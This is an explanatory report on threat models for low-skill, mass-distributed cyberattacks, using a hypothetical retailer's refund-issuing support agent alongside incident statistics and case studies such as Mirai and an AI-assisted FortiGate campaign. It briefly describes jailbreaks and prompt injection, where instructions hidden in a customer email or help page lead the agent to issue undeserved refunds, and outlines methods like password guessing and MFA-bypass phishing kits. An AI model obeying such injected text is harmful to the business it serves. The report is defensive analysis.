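# Threat models for low-skill, mass-distributed cyberattacks on deployed AI systems

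## What a low-skill, mass-distributed attack is

A low-skill, mass-distributed cyberattack is an attempt by someone with little expertise to break into, misuse or disrupt computer systems by trying one ready-made method on a very large number of them. Typical methods are guessing common passwords, sending the same fraudulent email to a long list of addresses, and attacking known vulnerabilities, which are publicly disclosed software flaws. A fix is usually available, but some owners have not installed it. The low-skill attacker can run existing tools and follow instructions, but cannot write a new exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw) or adapt when the standard method fails. The attack is mass-distributed because adding a target takes almost no money or effort, so it can be worthwhile even if nearly every attempt fails. In a targeted attack, by contrast, the attacker concentrates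 on one chosen victim.

Companies that deploy AI models on the internet also face this problem. A deployed AI system is a model in use together with its server, keys, data, tools, extensions and user accounts, and any online shop has many of the same components. Attacks that take little skill can still do serious damage. *Unsophisticated Cyber Actor(s) Targeting Operational Technology*, a 2025 alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes attackers using elementary techniques against industrial control systems in the energy and transport sectors. The agency warned that when owners leave this equipment exposed and badly maintained, such attacks can disrupt operations and, in severe cases, cause physical damage.

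### The five parts of a threat model

A threat model is a stated set of assumptions about who the attackers are, what they want, and what they can do, reach and spend. "Hackers might get in" is not a threat model, because no event could show it to be wrong.

The attacker's goal matters mainly because it determines when they stop. An attacker seeking revenge may persist even when a target costs more than it yields, whereas one seeking money would give up. Abilities cover what the attacker can do unaided and with tools. Access is the attacker's starting position, such as that of a stranger, a registered customer or an employee. A system's attack surface is all the points at which an attacker can reach it, and initial access is the step by which the attacker first gets in. Initial access is also a heading in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques that investigators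 use to describe incidents in common terms. Budget includes time and equipment as well as money.

### Skill and number of targets

How much an attacker knows and how many victims they target are separate questions, though descriptions of attackers often conflate them. Attackers are usually pictured as either amateurs who try everyone or experts who pursue one victim, but some experts target many victims and some amateurs target only one.

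A gamer who pays a website to knock a rival's server offline is a low-skill attacker with one target. Someone who downloads published attack code and runs it against the whole internet also has little skill, but has many targets. RAND, a US research organisation, cites the Iranian nuclear programme as a single target of highly skilled attackers. The programme suffered a severe breach despite heavy investment in security. Highly skilled attacks on many targets are harder to document because the people capable of them tend to work in secret. RAND cites press reports that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011 and planned to place millions of physical and digital "implants".

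The distinction matters because a defence that adds a little time or expense to every attempt can ruin an attack that depends on a million attempts, but will barely slow an attacker who needs only one. AI assistance may also move an attacker along either scale. Uplift is the gain over what the same attacker achieves without AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) divides it into efficacy uplift (a better chance that an attack succeeds), volume uplift (more attacks) and target uplift (the ability to attack larger and better-defended victims).

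### RAND's five levels of attacker

The most useful scale for rating attackers comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues on how to stop thieves from copying an AI company's models. Its five operational capacity (OC) levels grade an operation by its people, time, money, infrastructure and prior access. Each level includes the capabilities of the levels below it.

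| Level | People | Time and budget | Means, and who typically operates there |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days, up to $1,000 | No existing infrastructure. Hobbyists, and experienced hackers who "spray and pray" |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person broadly capable in information security | Several weeks, up to $10,000 | Personal infrastructure. Individual professionals, and capable groups in their untargeted or low-priority work |
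| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months, up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access. Well-known criminal groups, disgruntled employees |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year, up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources such as legal cover. Leading state-sponsored groups, intelligence agencies |
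| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years, up to $1 billion | Access and infrastructure that a state developed over decades. A handful of operations by the most capable states |

Low-skill mass attacks fall in OC1, OC2 and the lower end of OC3, where small criminal groups run bought or copied tools on a larger scale. OC3 also includes insiders, but they require a separate threat model because they already have access and do not need to attack at scale.

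OC1 mixes skill with targeting, because it includes experienced hackers as long as their attack is completely untargeted. This is reasonable from the defender's side, because an expert who sends the same probe to a million addresses applies no expertise to any one of them. When a probe succeeds, however, the expert can stop and look around that system, at which point the operation is no longer OC1.

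Some methods need almost no capacity. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, adopted the OC levels and had experts rate 44 ways of stealing an AI company's research secrets. The experts judged several feasible even for OC1, including social engineering (tricking people into giving access) and exploiting exposed credentials, misconfigured systems or compromised software components. These methods succeed mostly because of the defender's human and process failures. The ratings concern research theft, so they apply only roughly to attacks on a shop's chatbot, though an attacker can use a leaked password in much the same way against either target.

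RAND's 2024 method scores feasibility as the chance that a single operation succeeds, and RAND notes that many attempts raise the chance that at least one will. This effect matters more for mass-distributed attacks than it did in RAND's analysis. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is one in a thousand, 5,000 attempts give a better than 99% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, because the same method usually fails against the same defense every time, so variety among the attackers matters as well as their number.

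### Mirai, 2016

Mirai was malicious software that took over cameras, video recorders and home routers and joined them into a botnet, a collection of hijacked machines under one controller. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis et al., 2017) reconstructed how it spread. An infected device probed random internet addresses for machines that offered Telnet, an old service for remote login. When one answered, the device tried ten username and password pairs, drawn at random from a list of 62. These were mostly factory settings, such as "admin" or "12345". If a pair worked, the device sent the address and login to a report server. A separate program then logged in, identified the type of machine and installed a matching copy of Mirai, and the newly infected device began scanning too.

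Mirai tried ten passwords from a list of 62 each time it visited a device. If each password was equally likely to be chosen, a camera with one listed password had only about a one in six chance of being compromised on each visit, but after ten visits the chance was about 83%. Mirai began to spread on 1 August 2016. It had infected 11,000 devices within ten minutes and 64,500 within twenty hours, and it levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000 in September. Since it scanned nearly four billion addresses, even the higher figure is only about one address in 13,000, a rate far too low for an attacker who had to try each address by hand.

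Factory passwords explain only part of Mirai's size. Mirai reached its often-quoted peak of 600,000 devices at the end of November, after later versions added an exploit for a flaw in home routers. Logging in with factory passwords also worked only where a password alone was enough to get in. Multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, would have stopped this method, as would a different password on each device.

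The word "distributed" has two meanings here. Capturing the devices was a mass-distributed attack because it used one method against billions of addresses. The botnet's operators then used the devices for distributed denial of service, in which many machines flood one victim with traffic until it becomes unreachable. This kind of attack is usually targeted. On 21 September 2016, a flood of 623 gigabits per second hit the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs. It was 35 times the average size of the 269 attacks recorded against the site since 2012.

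Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman, who built the Mirai botnet, were 20 or 21 when the US Justice Department announced their guilty pleas in December 2017. They had more skill than novices. Jha wrote code for the botnet, according to the court documents in eWeek's *Mirai IoT Botnet Creators Plead Guilty for Roles in Cyber-Attacks*, and the botnet had to scan quickly, run on several kinds of processor and take orders from a control server. Jha and White also ran a company that sold protection against denial-of-service attacks, as KrebsOnSecurity (2017) reported. Jha had separately spent nearly two years attacking the network of one university, Rutgers, so he was involved in attacks on a single target as well as on many.

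The three Mirai perpetrators did not need to know anything about the devices' owners, and they probably did not need a new vulnerability, though accounts differ on whether they used one. FCW's *Mirai botnet perpetrators plead guilty* (2017) reports that they used both known and previously unknown vulnerabilities, while the Justice Department says only that they tried to discover such vulnerabilities. Antonakakis and colleagues, who had the code and could watch its traffic, found that the original version relied on a fixed list of logins. That list included most of the logins in an earlier program, BASHLITE.

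After Jha posted Mirai's source code on a criminal forum at the end of September 2016, people needed to know much less to use it. Antonakakis and colleagues identified 33 separate groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure. One group kept adding passwords to its version but ranked only 19th by the traffic it drew at a large US internet provider. The group that drew the most traffic showed no changes to its code. That group also attacked Dyn, a company that translates website names into addresses, which disrupted Amazon, Netflix and PayPal, though its real target was probably gaming services. Unchanged code is only weak evidence about the operators' skill, but it is hard to see how more skill would have helped them.

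### Expertise for sale

Published code still has to be set up, and a market had long existed to spare buyers that work. Exploit kits, sold from the mid-2000s, packed attacks on several browser flaws into one web page, so the buyer only had to lure visitors there. Customers of "booter" services name a victim and pay for a denial-of-service attack. FCW reported that Mirai's builders admitted renting their botnet to other criminals, and the 5,046 victims that Antonakakis and colleagues counted resemble the targets of a booter service, with many game servers among unrelated sites. Phishing kits supply a copy of a bank's or email provider's login page and the program that collects what people type into it, and some sellers now also host the page and send the emails. In ransomware services, developers write the program that encrypts a victim's files and handle the payments, while "affiliates" carry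 out the break-ins for a share of the ransom. Affiliates can be quite skilled, so "ready-made" does not always mean "low-skill". But a threat model has to count any tools and services an attacker can afford among that attacker's abilities.

### An invented example: the retailer's support assistant

A hypothetical online retailer has 200,000 customer accounts and an AI support assistant. The assistant reads the shop's help pages and customers' emails, answers questions and can issue refunds of up to €50. This makes it an AI agent, meaning a model that acts through tools as well as producing text.

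The model is open-weight, so anyone can download its parameters and run it without the developer's safeguards. The retailer runs it on a rented server, which keeps customer data in-house but also means that no model developer is watching for abuse. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, notes that open release limits the monitoring of misuse compared with offering a model only through the developer's own service. The server also holds the keys (long passwords for programs) that the assistant uses to access the mail and payment systems. The retailer has also installed one third-party agent skill, a package of instructions and scripts that extends what an agent can do, so whoever wrote the skill has in effect written part of the assistant.

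Two kinds of attack are possible only because the system contains a model. In a jailbreak, a user gets the model to do what its developer has forbidden, for instance by presenting the request as part of a story. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that the model reads, such as a customer's email or a help page, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. Neither requires programming, and others can copy and paste wording that works.

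For this retailer, "many targets" has two meanings. Someone scanning the internet can target billions of addresses, and the retailer's server is one of them. Someone who has found a wording that produces an undeserved refund, or who has a list of passwords stolen elsewhere, can target the retailer's 200,000 accounts. A single €50 refund would not be worth an afternoon of a skilled attacker's time, but the same trick across 1,000 accounts comes to €50,000.

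A first threat model for the assistant might assume that the attacker is a stranger, or a customer with an ordinary account, who has no particular interest in this shop. The goal is money, through refunds, accounts worth reselling or free use of the rented server. The attacker can run downloaded tools and paste in text that worked for others, but gives up when these fail. The attacker can reach the chat window, the email address, the customer login page, anything the server exposes to the internet, and possibly the public source of the agent skill. The budget is a few days and under $1,000, as in OC1. These assumptions exclude someone prepared to study this one shop for a month and an employee who knows the server password.

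## Finding out which attacks are common

The retailer's first threat model describes a stranger with a few days and under $1,000, but it doesn't show whether that stranger is more likely to guess a password or attack an unpatched server. To rank attacks by likelihood, the retailer needs base rates. A base rate is how often something happens across a whole group, such as the percentage of online shops that lose customer data through a stolen password in a given year.

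Agencies and security companies collect reports of attacks and work out what share began in a particular way. Their published statistics rarely include the chance that an organization will have a break-in. If 30% of recorded break-ins began with a software flaw, a shop still cannot work out its own chance of a break-in, because nobody counted the shops that had none. The shares can still show which routes deserve attention first, as long as the reader knows which attacks were included.

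### Denial of service dominates the counts

*ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025), the yearly survey of attacks in Europe by the EU's cybersecurity agency, covers 4,875 incidents from July 2024 to June 2025. About 77% were denial-of-service attacks and about 18% were intrusions. Only 2% of the denial-of-service attacks disrupted a service. Most of them came from hacktivists, who attack to promote a political cause. A single Russian group, NoName057(16), made over 60% of the claims of responsibility, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishing Dominates EU-Wide Intrusions, says ENISA*.

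These proportions partly reflect how ENISA finds its cases. Its analysts rely mainly on open sources, with some anonymised information from EU governments and partner organisations. Hacktivists announce their own attacks because they want an audience. Spies don't announce theirs, and Boutemeur and colleagues note that accounts of espionage campaigns typically appear between six months and more than four years late.

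ENISA's 2026 edition covers calendar 2025, so the first half of that year falls in both editions. Help Net Security's *Europe’s technology backbone is becoming a cyber target* (2026) reports that the new edition contains 8,257 incidents, of which 51.3% were denial of service and 39.5% were unauthorised access. The percentages work out at roughly 3,740 denial-of-service attacks in the earlier edition and 4,240 in the later one. Their share still fell sharply because the other category grew faster, from about 870 "intrusions" to about 3,260 cases of "unauthorised access". These figures don't establish that break-ins almost quadrupled, because the label changed between editions and ENISA may also have collected more widely.

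For the retailer, denial of service is mostly a distraction at this stage. It might close the shop for an afternoon, but it doesn't let anyone into the server or the customer accounts, and a shop is an unlikely political target. Larger organisations seem to agree. CursDeGuvernare's *Peste 57% din atacurile cibernetice din 2025 asupra entităților din UE* (2026) reports that representatives of organisations in critical EU sectors described these attacks to ENISA as background noise and worried far more about ransomware. Ideology motivated 57.3% of the incidents in the 2026 edition. Money, which motivates the retailer's attacker, accounted for 29.2%.

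### How intruders get in

Excluding denial of service, the two main candidates for the most common attack are phishing and the exploitation of software vulnerabilities. In the 2025 edition, Boutemeur and colleagues attributed about 60% of observed cases to phishing, which they defined broadly to include fraudulent phone calls and malicious advertisements. Exploitation of vulnerabilities accounted for 21.3%, botnets for 9.9%, malicious applications for 8% and insiders for 0.8%.

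The 60% is phishing's share of observed cases, not of successful break-ins. ENISA's own summary, *EU consistently targeted by diverse yet convergent threat groups*, lists phishing and exploitation as the two leading "intrusion access points", but only 27% of the phishing cases led to a recorded intrusion, against nearly 70% of the exploitation cases. Out of every 100 observed cases, phishing therefore led to a recorded intrusion in about 16 and exploitation in about 15. Phishing could still have led to many more intrusions than exploitation, since ENISA classified what followed in the other 73% of phishing cases as unknown.

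CERT-EU, the team that protects the EU's institutions, saw a similar difference between attempts and successes. Its *Threat Landscape Report 2025* (2026) covers 2025 and combines the team's monitoring with outside reports about suppliers, partners and related sectors. Phishing was among the methods attackers tried most often, but it seemed to succeed rarely relative to the number of attempts. Of the nine significant incidents the team responded to, seven began when attackers exploited a vulnerability, one came through a service provider, and investigators could not establish how the last one began.

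Seven out of nine is 78%, but with so few cases, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 45% to 94% even if they were a random sample. They are far from random, because several involved the same attacker and CERT-EU gives priority to espionage and to attacks on internet-facing software. Two of the seven used zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that attackers exploit before a fix exists. Someone who can only run existing tools would not normally have those.

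Verizon, a US telecommunications company that also investigates cyberattacks, uses a stricter unit. It defines an incident as any event that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, and a breach as an incident in which data is confirmed to have reached someone unauthorised. A flood of traffic that knocks a website offline is an incident but not a breach, and a phishing email that the recipient deletes is neither. Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report* combines the company's own investigations with cases from outside contributors, such as police forces and other security firms, and recent editions have each covered twelve months ending in October. The 2026 edition covers over 22,000 breaches. Attackers got in by exploiting vulnerabilities in 31% of them and through credential abuse, meaning the use of stolen or guessed logins, in 13%.

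Of all these figures, Verizon's are probably the closest match to the retailer's fears about its customer data. They fit its other worries less well, because a customer who tricks the assistant into an undeserved refund, or a stranger who runs their own jobs on the rented server, may never obtain any data.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) received 1,831 reports of attacks between 1 September 2025 and 31 August 2026, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant, according to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began through one of four routes: exploitation of public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, and exploitation of remote services. The combined figure doesn't show which of the four is most common, but it suggests that defending a few familiar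 routes would address most of the problem, at least at large organisations.

### The cases with no known cause

ENISA's 2026 edition identified the method in only 5.2% of unauthorised-access incidents, or about 170 of 3,260, according to Help Net Security. Exploitation of software flaws accounted for 60.4% of those, or about 100 cases. With so few methods identified, these figures don't settle whether exploitation is the most common method overall.

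The true share involving exploitation could be anywhere from about 3%, if none of the remaining 95% involved it, to about 98%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, but the data alone cannot rule either out.

The identified cases may also be unrepresentative. When criminals attack a flaw in a widely used product, the manufacturer and outside researchers look for victims. But a login with a stolen password looks much like the owner's login. Suppose each method causes 100 break-ins, and investigators identify the cause in 20 of the exploitation cases and 5 of the password cases. Exploitation would then make up 80% of the identified cases, even though the two methods were equally common. Collecting more cases would not help, because the same bias would apply to the new ones.

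### Small victims and unskilled attackers

A small shop that loses €2,000 to a fraudster has little reason to tell a national agency, and journalists are unlikely to cover it. Surveys avoid part of this problem by asking a sample of businesses directly. ITPro's *Depressingly familiar* reports that 43% of businesses in the UK government's 2025/26 survey had experienced a breach or attack in the previous year. The figure was 42% for micro businesses, the smallest category, and 69% for large ones. The UK has over a million businesses with employees, so 43% implies hundreds of thousands of affected firms, while the NCSC received 1,831 reports.

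The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the survey counts attacks as well as breaches, and many of those attacks were presumably phishing emails that did no harm. The NCSC's Early Warning service, which alerts organisations to signs of an attack, offers a better clue. According to ITPro, it notified 8,500 organisations of suspected compromises, more than four times the number of attacks the agency heard about. Some of the suspected compromises will have been false alarms, but most small compromises probably never enter the national figures.

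The survey also misses some attacks, since a business can only report what it noticed. Large firms employ people to look for attacks, which may explain part of the difference between 69% and 42%. But unlike the incident collections, the survey gives the percentage of all businesses that reported each type of attack in a year, which was 38% for phishing and 1% for ransomware.

Attackers' skill is harder to find in the data than the size of their attacks. ENISA sorts attackers mainly by motive and affiliation. CERT-EU classified 16% of the activity it recorded as opportunistic, which is probably the closest figure to a count of untargeted attacks. But that classification is a judgement about motive, and experts can be opportunistic too. Defenders therefore have to use an attack's method to infer how much skill it requires.

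The inference is fairly easy for phishing, because criminals sell it as a service. Boutemeur and colleagues describe Darcula, a platform that imitates more than 200 organisations and has reached victims in over 100 countries, and they note that such services let low-skill operators impersonate trusted brands. Some kits also get past multi-factor authentication. They place the attacker between the victim and the real login page, pass along what the victim types, and capture the session after the login succeeds. CERT-EU recorded successful compromises by this method among the institutions it protects. The retailer therefore can't assume that every kind of multi-factor authentication protects its staff accounts from amateurs.

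Once somebody publishes a working exploit for a software flaw, an amateur may be able to use it too. ENISA found that widespread campaigns begin within days of a flaw's disclosure.

Skilled attackers also use easy methods, however. techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026) summarises the NCSC's findings from its 337 incidents and notes that even state-linked intruders often used flaws for which the victim had not installed an available fix in time. So the 31% in Verizon's data includes professionals. The figure is a reasonable guide to how attackers get in, but using it to count break-ins by amateurs would overstate their number.

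### Three figures to handle with care

ENISA has revised its 2025 edition, which people had questioned because of its citations. Researchers at Westfälische Hochschule, a German university, found false sources in two ENISA reports from October and November 2025, according to heise online's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*. In one of the reports, 26 of 492 footnotes were wrong. One link to a supposed Microsoft page contained the name "APT29", although Microsoft calls that Russian group Midnight Blizzard. ENISA admitted the errors and said it had used AI for minor editorial revisions.

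The change log in version 1.2 of *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* lists two edits, in December 2025 and January 2026, both described only as "References edited". The timing suggests that ENISA was responding to the false footnotes, and CISAC's *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* confirms that ENISA issued a revised version that corrected some links. The main statistics appear unchanged, since Infosecurity Magazine's coverage of the original report gave the same 4,875 incidents and the same shares for phishing, exploitation and denial of service. Those numbers come from ENISA's own collection of incidents, so a bad footnote does not directly undermine them, though it matters more for claims that ENISA took from other sources.

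One such claim, in the report's executive summary, is that AI-supported phishing reportedly made up more than 80% of observed social engineering worldwide by early 2025. The chapter on AI makes a narrower claim, that over 80% of phishing emails identified between September 2024 and February 2025 used AI to some extent. Its footnote cites KnowBe4, a company that sells email security and staff training. KnowBe4's *Phishing Threat Trends Report* (2025) found "some use of AI" in 82.6% of the phishing emails it analysed, using data from the company's own email security product. The figure for 2024 as a whole was 73.8%.

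A finding about one company's email data thus became a claim about all phishing emails, and then about all social engineering in the world, which also includes phone calls and fake job interviews. Infosecurity Magazine repeated the broadest version. Even the original is hard to interpret, because KnowBe4's announcement does not explain how the company recognised AI use, and "some use" could mean anything from a fully machine-written message to a corrected sentence. In one attack that KnowBe4 examined, the AI-generated part was meaningless filler in an attachment, meant to confuse security scanners. The 82.6% figure is decent evidence that AI-assisted phishing was common in one vendor's data, but it cannot show that AI made the attacks more successful, because it includes no comparison with phishing written without AI. ENISA's own later assessment was more modest. Professional Security's *EU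 Threat Landscape* reports that the agency found in the 2026 edition that attackers were using AI "often in a supporting role".

The third figure is the NCSC's count of nationally significant incidents, which fell from 204 in its previous annual review to 80 in the review of November 2026. The cause is not established, so the drop may not mean that serious attacks fell by 60%. *NCSC Annual Review*, a summary by the British technology trade association techUK, gives the new figure but mentions neither a reason for the fall nor a change of definition.

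Another NCSC figure makes a simple decline harder to believe. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber-Attacks on UK CNI, NCSC Warns* (2026) reports that the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, said in June 2026 that it had dealt with 200 incidents affecting critical national infrastructure between June 2025 and May 2026. Nine of those twelve months fall in the year with only 80 nationally significant incidents. Unless well over half of the 200 happened in the summer of 2025, many attacks on critical infrastructure did not qualify as nationally significant. The label evidently depends on a judgement about severity, so the count could drop without any change in the attacks if staff began to apply it more strictly. This could explain the decline, but no evidence so far confirms it.

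CERT-EU recorded a similar fall, from 15 significant incidents in 2024 to nine in 2025, and explicitly declined to treat it as a sign of reduced threats or better defences. The same caution seems right for the NCSC's figure. Neither trend matters much to the retailer, since a €50,000 refund fraud would be unlikely to count as nationally significant in any year.

### Entry routes for the retailer's assistant

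The table below applies these figures to the retailer. Apart from the UK survey result, the rates are shares of recorded cases, so they do not give the shop's chance of an attack and should not be added together. The skill ratings are inferences from each attack's method. Confidence refers to how well each figure is likely to apply to a small online shop.

The last row has no rate because none of the shares above covers attacks through the assistant's own inputs. Boutemeur and colleagues judged from public evidence that criminals misuse AI tools more often than they try to compromise AI systems. But if a shop's assistant pays out a bogus refund, the shop may record it as fraud, and the case would never reach a collection of cyber incidents. The retailer should therefore treat the rate as unknown rather than zero.

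| Entry route | Source and rate | Skill needed | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpatched software on the rented server | Verizon: 31% of breaches. Boutemeur and colleagues: 21.3% of observed cases. CERT-EU: seven of nine significant incidents | Low once a working exploit is public, high for a zero-day | High that the route is common, low for the exact share |
| Phishing of the retailer's staff | Boutemeur and colleagues: about 60% of observed cases, with a recorded intrusion in 27% of those. ITPro: 38% of UK businesses in a year | Low with a bought or rented kit | High for attempts, low for successes |
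| Stolen or guessed passwords for staff or customer accounts | Verizon: 13% of breaches | Low | Medium for staff accounts, low for customer accounts |
| Remote-access service left open on the server | ITPro: one of four routes behind 88% of incidents at large organisations, with no separate share | Low if the attacker only guesses passwords, higher for a new flaw | Low |
| Malicious or compromised supplier, including the author of the agent skill | Boutemeur and colleagues: 8% of observed cases for malicious applications. CERT-EU: one of nine significant incidents, through a service provider | Low for a copied package, higher for breaking into a trusted supplier | Low, because neither figure measures agent skills |
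| Jailbreak in the chat window, or prompt injection in an email or help page | No rate available | Low if the attacker copies wording that works | None for frequency |

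## What low-skill attackers did in documented campaigns

Incident statistics show how attackers get in, but agencies rarely record how skilled the attackers were. Case studies are better for judging skill because an investigator who follows one attacker for weeks can see which tools they ran, what they did when a tool failed, and whether they came back.

Investigators judged that the attackers in the four cases below had limited skill, and in three of the cases the attackers relied heavily on AI. None of the attackers attacked a deployed AI model, so the cases are more relevant to the retailer's server and staff logins than to its chat window.

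### The FortiGate campaign, 2026

The Amazon Web Services report *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes how a Russian-speaking individual or small group got into over 600 FortiGate devices in more than 55 countries. The campaign ran from 11 January to 18 February 2026, an average of about 15 devices a day. A FortiGate is a firewall, which controls traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. It can also run a virtual private network (VPN), which lets staff connect to the organisation's network from elsewhere. Administrators configure it through a management page that strangers on the internet should not be able to reach.

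The investigators saw no sign that the attacker used a flaw in the FortiGate software. The attacker's tools scanned the internet for management pages and tried commonly reused passwords. The devices they got into required only a password. The victims had little else in common. Some devices had neighbouring internet addresses, which suggests they belonged to one large organisation or to a company that manages networks for many clients. The number of organisations affected could therefore be quite different from 600.

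The attacker wanted the firewall's configuration file, which contains administrators' passwords, VPN passwords in recoverable form and a map of the network behind the device. The attacker used AI-assisted scripts to decrypt and sort these files, then used the stolen logins to connect to the victims' internal networks. There they ran a custom program that used two open-source scanners to list the machines and look for known vulnerabilities.

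Their main target there was Active Directory, the Microsoft system that manages accounts on an organisation's Windows computers. At several organisations they copied its complete credential database. In at least one, the chief administrator's password was weak or the same as one in the firewall's file. They also tried to get into backup servers, as ransomware criminals often do so that victims cannot restore their files without paying. AWS considers all this consistent with preparation for ransomware, but reports no case in which the attacker encrypted anything.

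The attacker's notes record many failures. The attacker tried several known vulnerabilities and found that the owner had patched the service, closed the port or installed a version without the flaw. In their final assessment of one victim, they described the most important systems as "well-protected". When they met defences like these, they moved on to easier victims.

The attacker used at least two commercial AI services, one for most of the programming and planning and a second for help when stuck inside a particular network. They once submitted a victim's entire internal layout, including machine names and working passwords, and asked for a plan to reach systems that their existing tools could not open. The plans included estimated success rates and technically accurate commands, but the attacker struggled whenever a network differed from the plan. They could not compile a custom exploit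 or work out why one had failed.

AWS rated the attacker's own ability as low to medium, judging from the notes, the code and the pattern of failures. The code had comments that merely repeated function names, and more effort had gone into formatting than reliability. AWS also believes an operation of this size would previously have needed a larger and more skilled team. The number and variety of custom tools are better evidence for this than the break-ins, which don't establish it on their own because Mirai spread much faster without AI. However, a case study has no comparison group, so it can't measure uplift.

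### Hacktivists at the controls, 2023–2025

CISA's short alert of May 2025 about attacks on industrial control systems named no group. On 9 December, CISA, the FBI, the National Security Agency and more than 20 other bodies issued a longer advisory, *Pro-Russia Hacktivists Conduct Opportunistic Attacks Against US and Global Critical Infrastructure* (2025), which names four groups: Cyber Army of Russia Reborn (CARR), NoName057(16), Z-Pentest and Sector16. Their targets include water, food and energy companies.

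Operators in these industries control machinery through human-machine interfaces, screens on which they can, for example, check the level in a tank or change the speed of a pump. Some owners make these screens available over the internet through VNC, a type of remote-desktop software that lets someone elsewhere see the screen and click on it. This lets an engineer work from home, but it also lets a stranger use the screen if the device has no password or still has its factory password.

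The groups scan for VNC services on their usual ports, then run a password-guessing program from a rented temporary server. Once in, they record the screen while changing whatever settings it offers, and then disconnect. They try to find out whose equipment it was only after disconnecting, which suggests that they don't pick their targets in advance, and they frequently name the wrong victim.

The attackers have altered operating limits, renamed devices, switched off alarms and changed passwords to lock out the operators. The most common effect victims reported was a temporary "loss of view", which forced staff to manage the process by hand instead of remotely. CISA says owners may have to hire a specialist to reprogram the controllers and may lose production while they wait. Some attacks caused physical damage, but none had injured anyone by the time of the advisory, although the targets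 included occupied factories and community facilities.

The agencies judged the groups to have limited technical knowledge, because the groups often misunderstand the processes they try to disrupt and can't predict what their changes will do. An attacker who doesn't know what a setting controls may change it to no effect, but may also cause an accident they could not have planned.

The groups want attention and regularly exaggerate, so their own accounts are unreliable. CARR claimed intrusions at a European wastewater plant in October 2023 and at two American dairy farms the following month, but these claims don't prove serious disruption. CISA notes that operators may have caused some of the real shutdowns themselves by switching devices off while responding.

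Some of these attackers also had more support than their methods suggest, so the retailer shouldn't infer a small budget from a simple method. CISA and its partners believe a unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, probably helped to create CARR and paid for its denial-of-service tools. They also believe an organisation set up on behalf of the Kremlin created NoName057(16), and that its employees developed the group's denial-of-service program.

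The simplicity of the method also makes it easy to pass on. In September 2024, administrators from CARR and NoName057(16) founded Z-Pentest, partly because the CARR administrators were unhappy with the GRU's support. Sector16, a novice group, appeared in January 2025. It claimed an intrusion jointly with Z-Pentest and later claimed others alone. The agencies think it likely that the groups share techniques, and this sequence is consistent with that, though Sector16's solo claims may be exaggerated too. WaterISAC, a security body for water utilities, reports in its notice *Hacktivists Activity Targeting Critical Infrastructure Surged in 2025* (2026) that hacktivists targeted industrial controls more often during 2025, and it expects the threat to continue.

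### GREYVIBE, 2025–2026

WithSecure, a Finnish security company, gave the name GREYVIBE to a Russian-speaking group that spies mainly on Ukrainians. *GREYVIBE* (Hassan Nejad, 2026) traces the group's campaigns from August 2025 to April 2026. The group sent emails that appeared to come from Ukrainian officials or an energy company, with links to files that installed a remote-control program. It also built websites for a fake adult club and posed as women on Telegram to direct men to the sites. These delivered spyware for Android phones and remote-control programs for Windows computers. Many of the victims were in Kharkiv, and some were Ukrainian combatants.

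The group used ChatGPT, Google Gemini and the image generator Ideogram to make its lures, and also used AI to help with its malware and the commands it ran on victims' computers. The group still made elementary mistakes. A file disguised as a PDF of conference materials had the icon of a video software package. The fake club campaign used the same unusual icon, which helped connect the file to that campaign. One developer left a username in some files. The group also uploaded hundreds of test samples to VirusTotal, a public site that checks files for malware and makes samples available to researchers.

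The group's most serious error was in LegionRelay, a remote-control program it probably wrote with AI assistance. Design flaws exposed part of the program's backend, and WithSecure used them to watch the group's activity on victims' machines for several months.

Hassan Nejad rates the group as low to moderate in sophistication because of its repeated security failures, its general methods and its heavy reliance on AI. Whether reliance on AI shows low skill is debatable. He also suggests that the group may have used AI to write code unlike its earlier work, so that nobody could connect it to past operations, and a skilled group could have the same motive. If investigators count AI use as evidence of low skill, their cases can't serve as independent evidence that low-skill attackers depend on AI.

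GREYVIBE is a borderline case of a mass attacker because it chose many of its victims deliberately, pursued them for months and had its own malware. Some of its members may be current or former professional criminals, and WithSecure found cryptocurrency-mining software on a few infected machines, which is unusual for a state spying operation. The case is useful mainly because it shows that an attacker can be both careless and persistent.

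### A ransomware seller in Britain, 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a UK-based seller who used the company's AI model, Claude, to build ransomware and advertised it on criminal forums from at least January 2025. The basic program cost $400, a version with a control panel for managing victims cost $800, and a tool for hiding programs from antivirus software cost $1,200.

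The ransomware encrypted only the first 256 kilobytes of each file, which is much faster than encrypting whole files and still makes many of them unusable. It also deleted the copies that Windows keeps for recovery and used several techniques to avoid security software. Anthropic concluded that the seller could not have written or fixed these parts alone. It based this on what the seller asked Claude to do, which is fairly direct evidence, though the seller may have delegated some work they were able to do themselves.

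Anthropic called the product capable but identified no buyers or victims, so the harm is unknown. In a threat model, the seller matters as a supplier, because an OC1 attacker can afford the $400 price and needs even less skill than the person who made the program.

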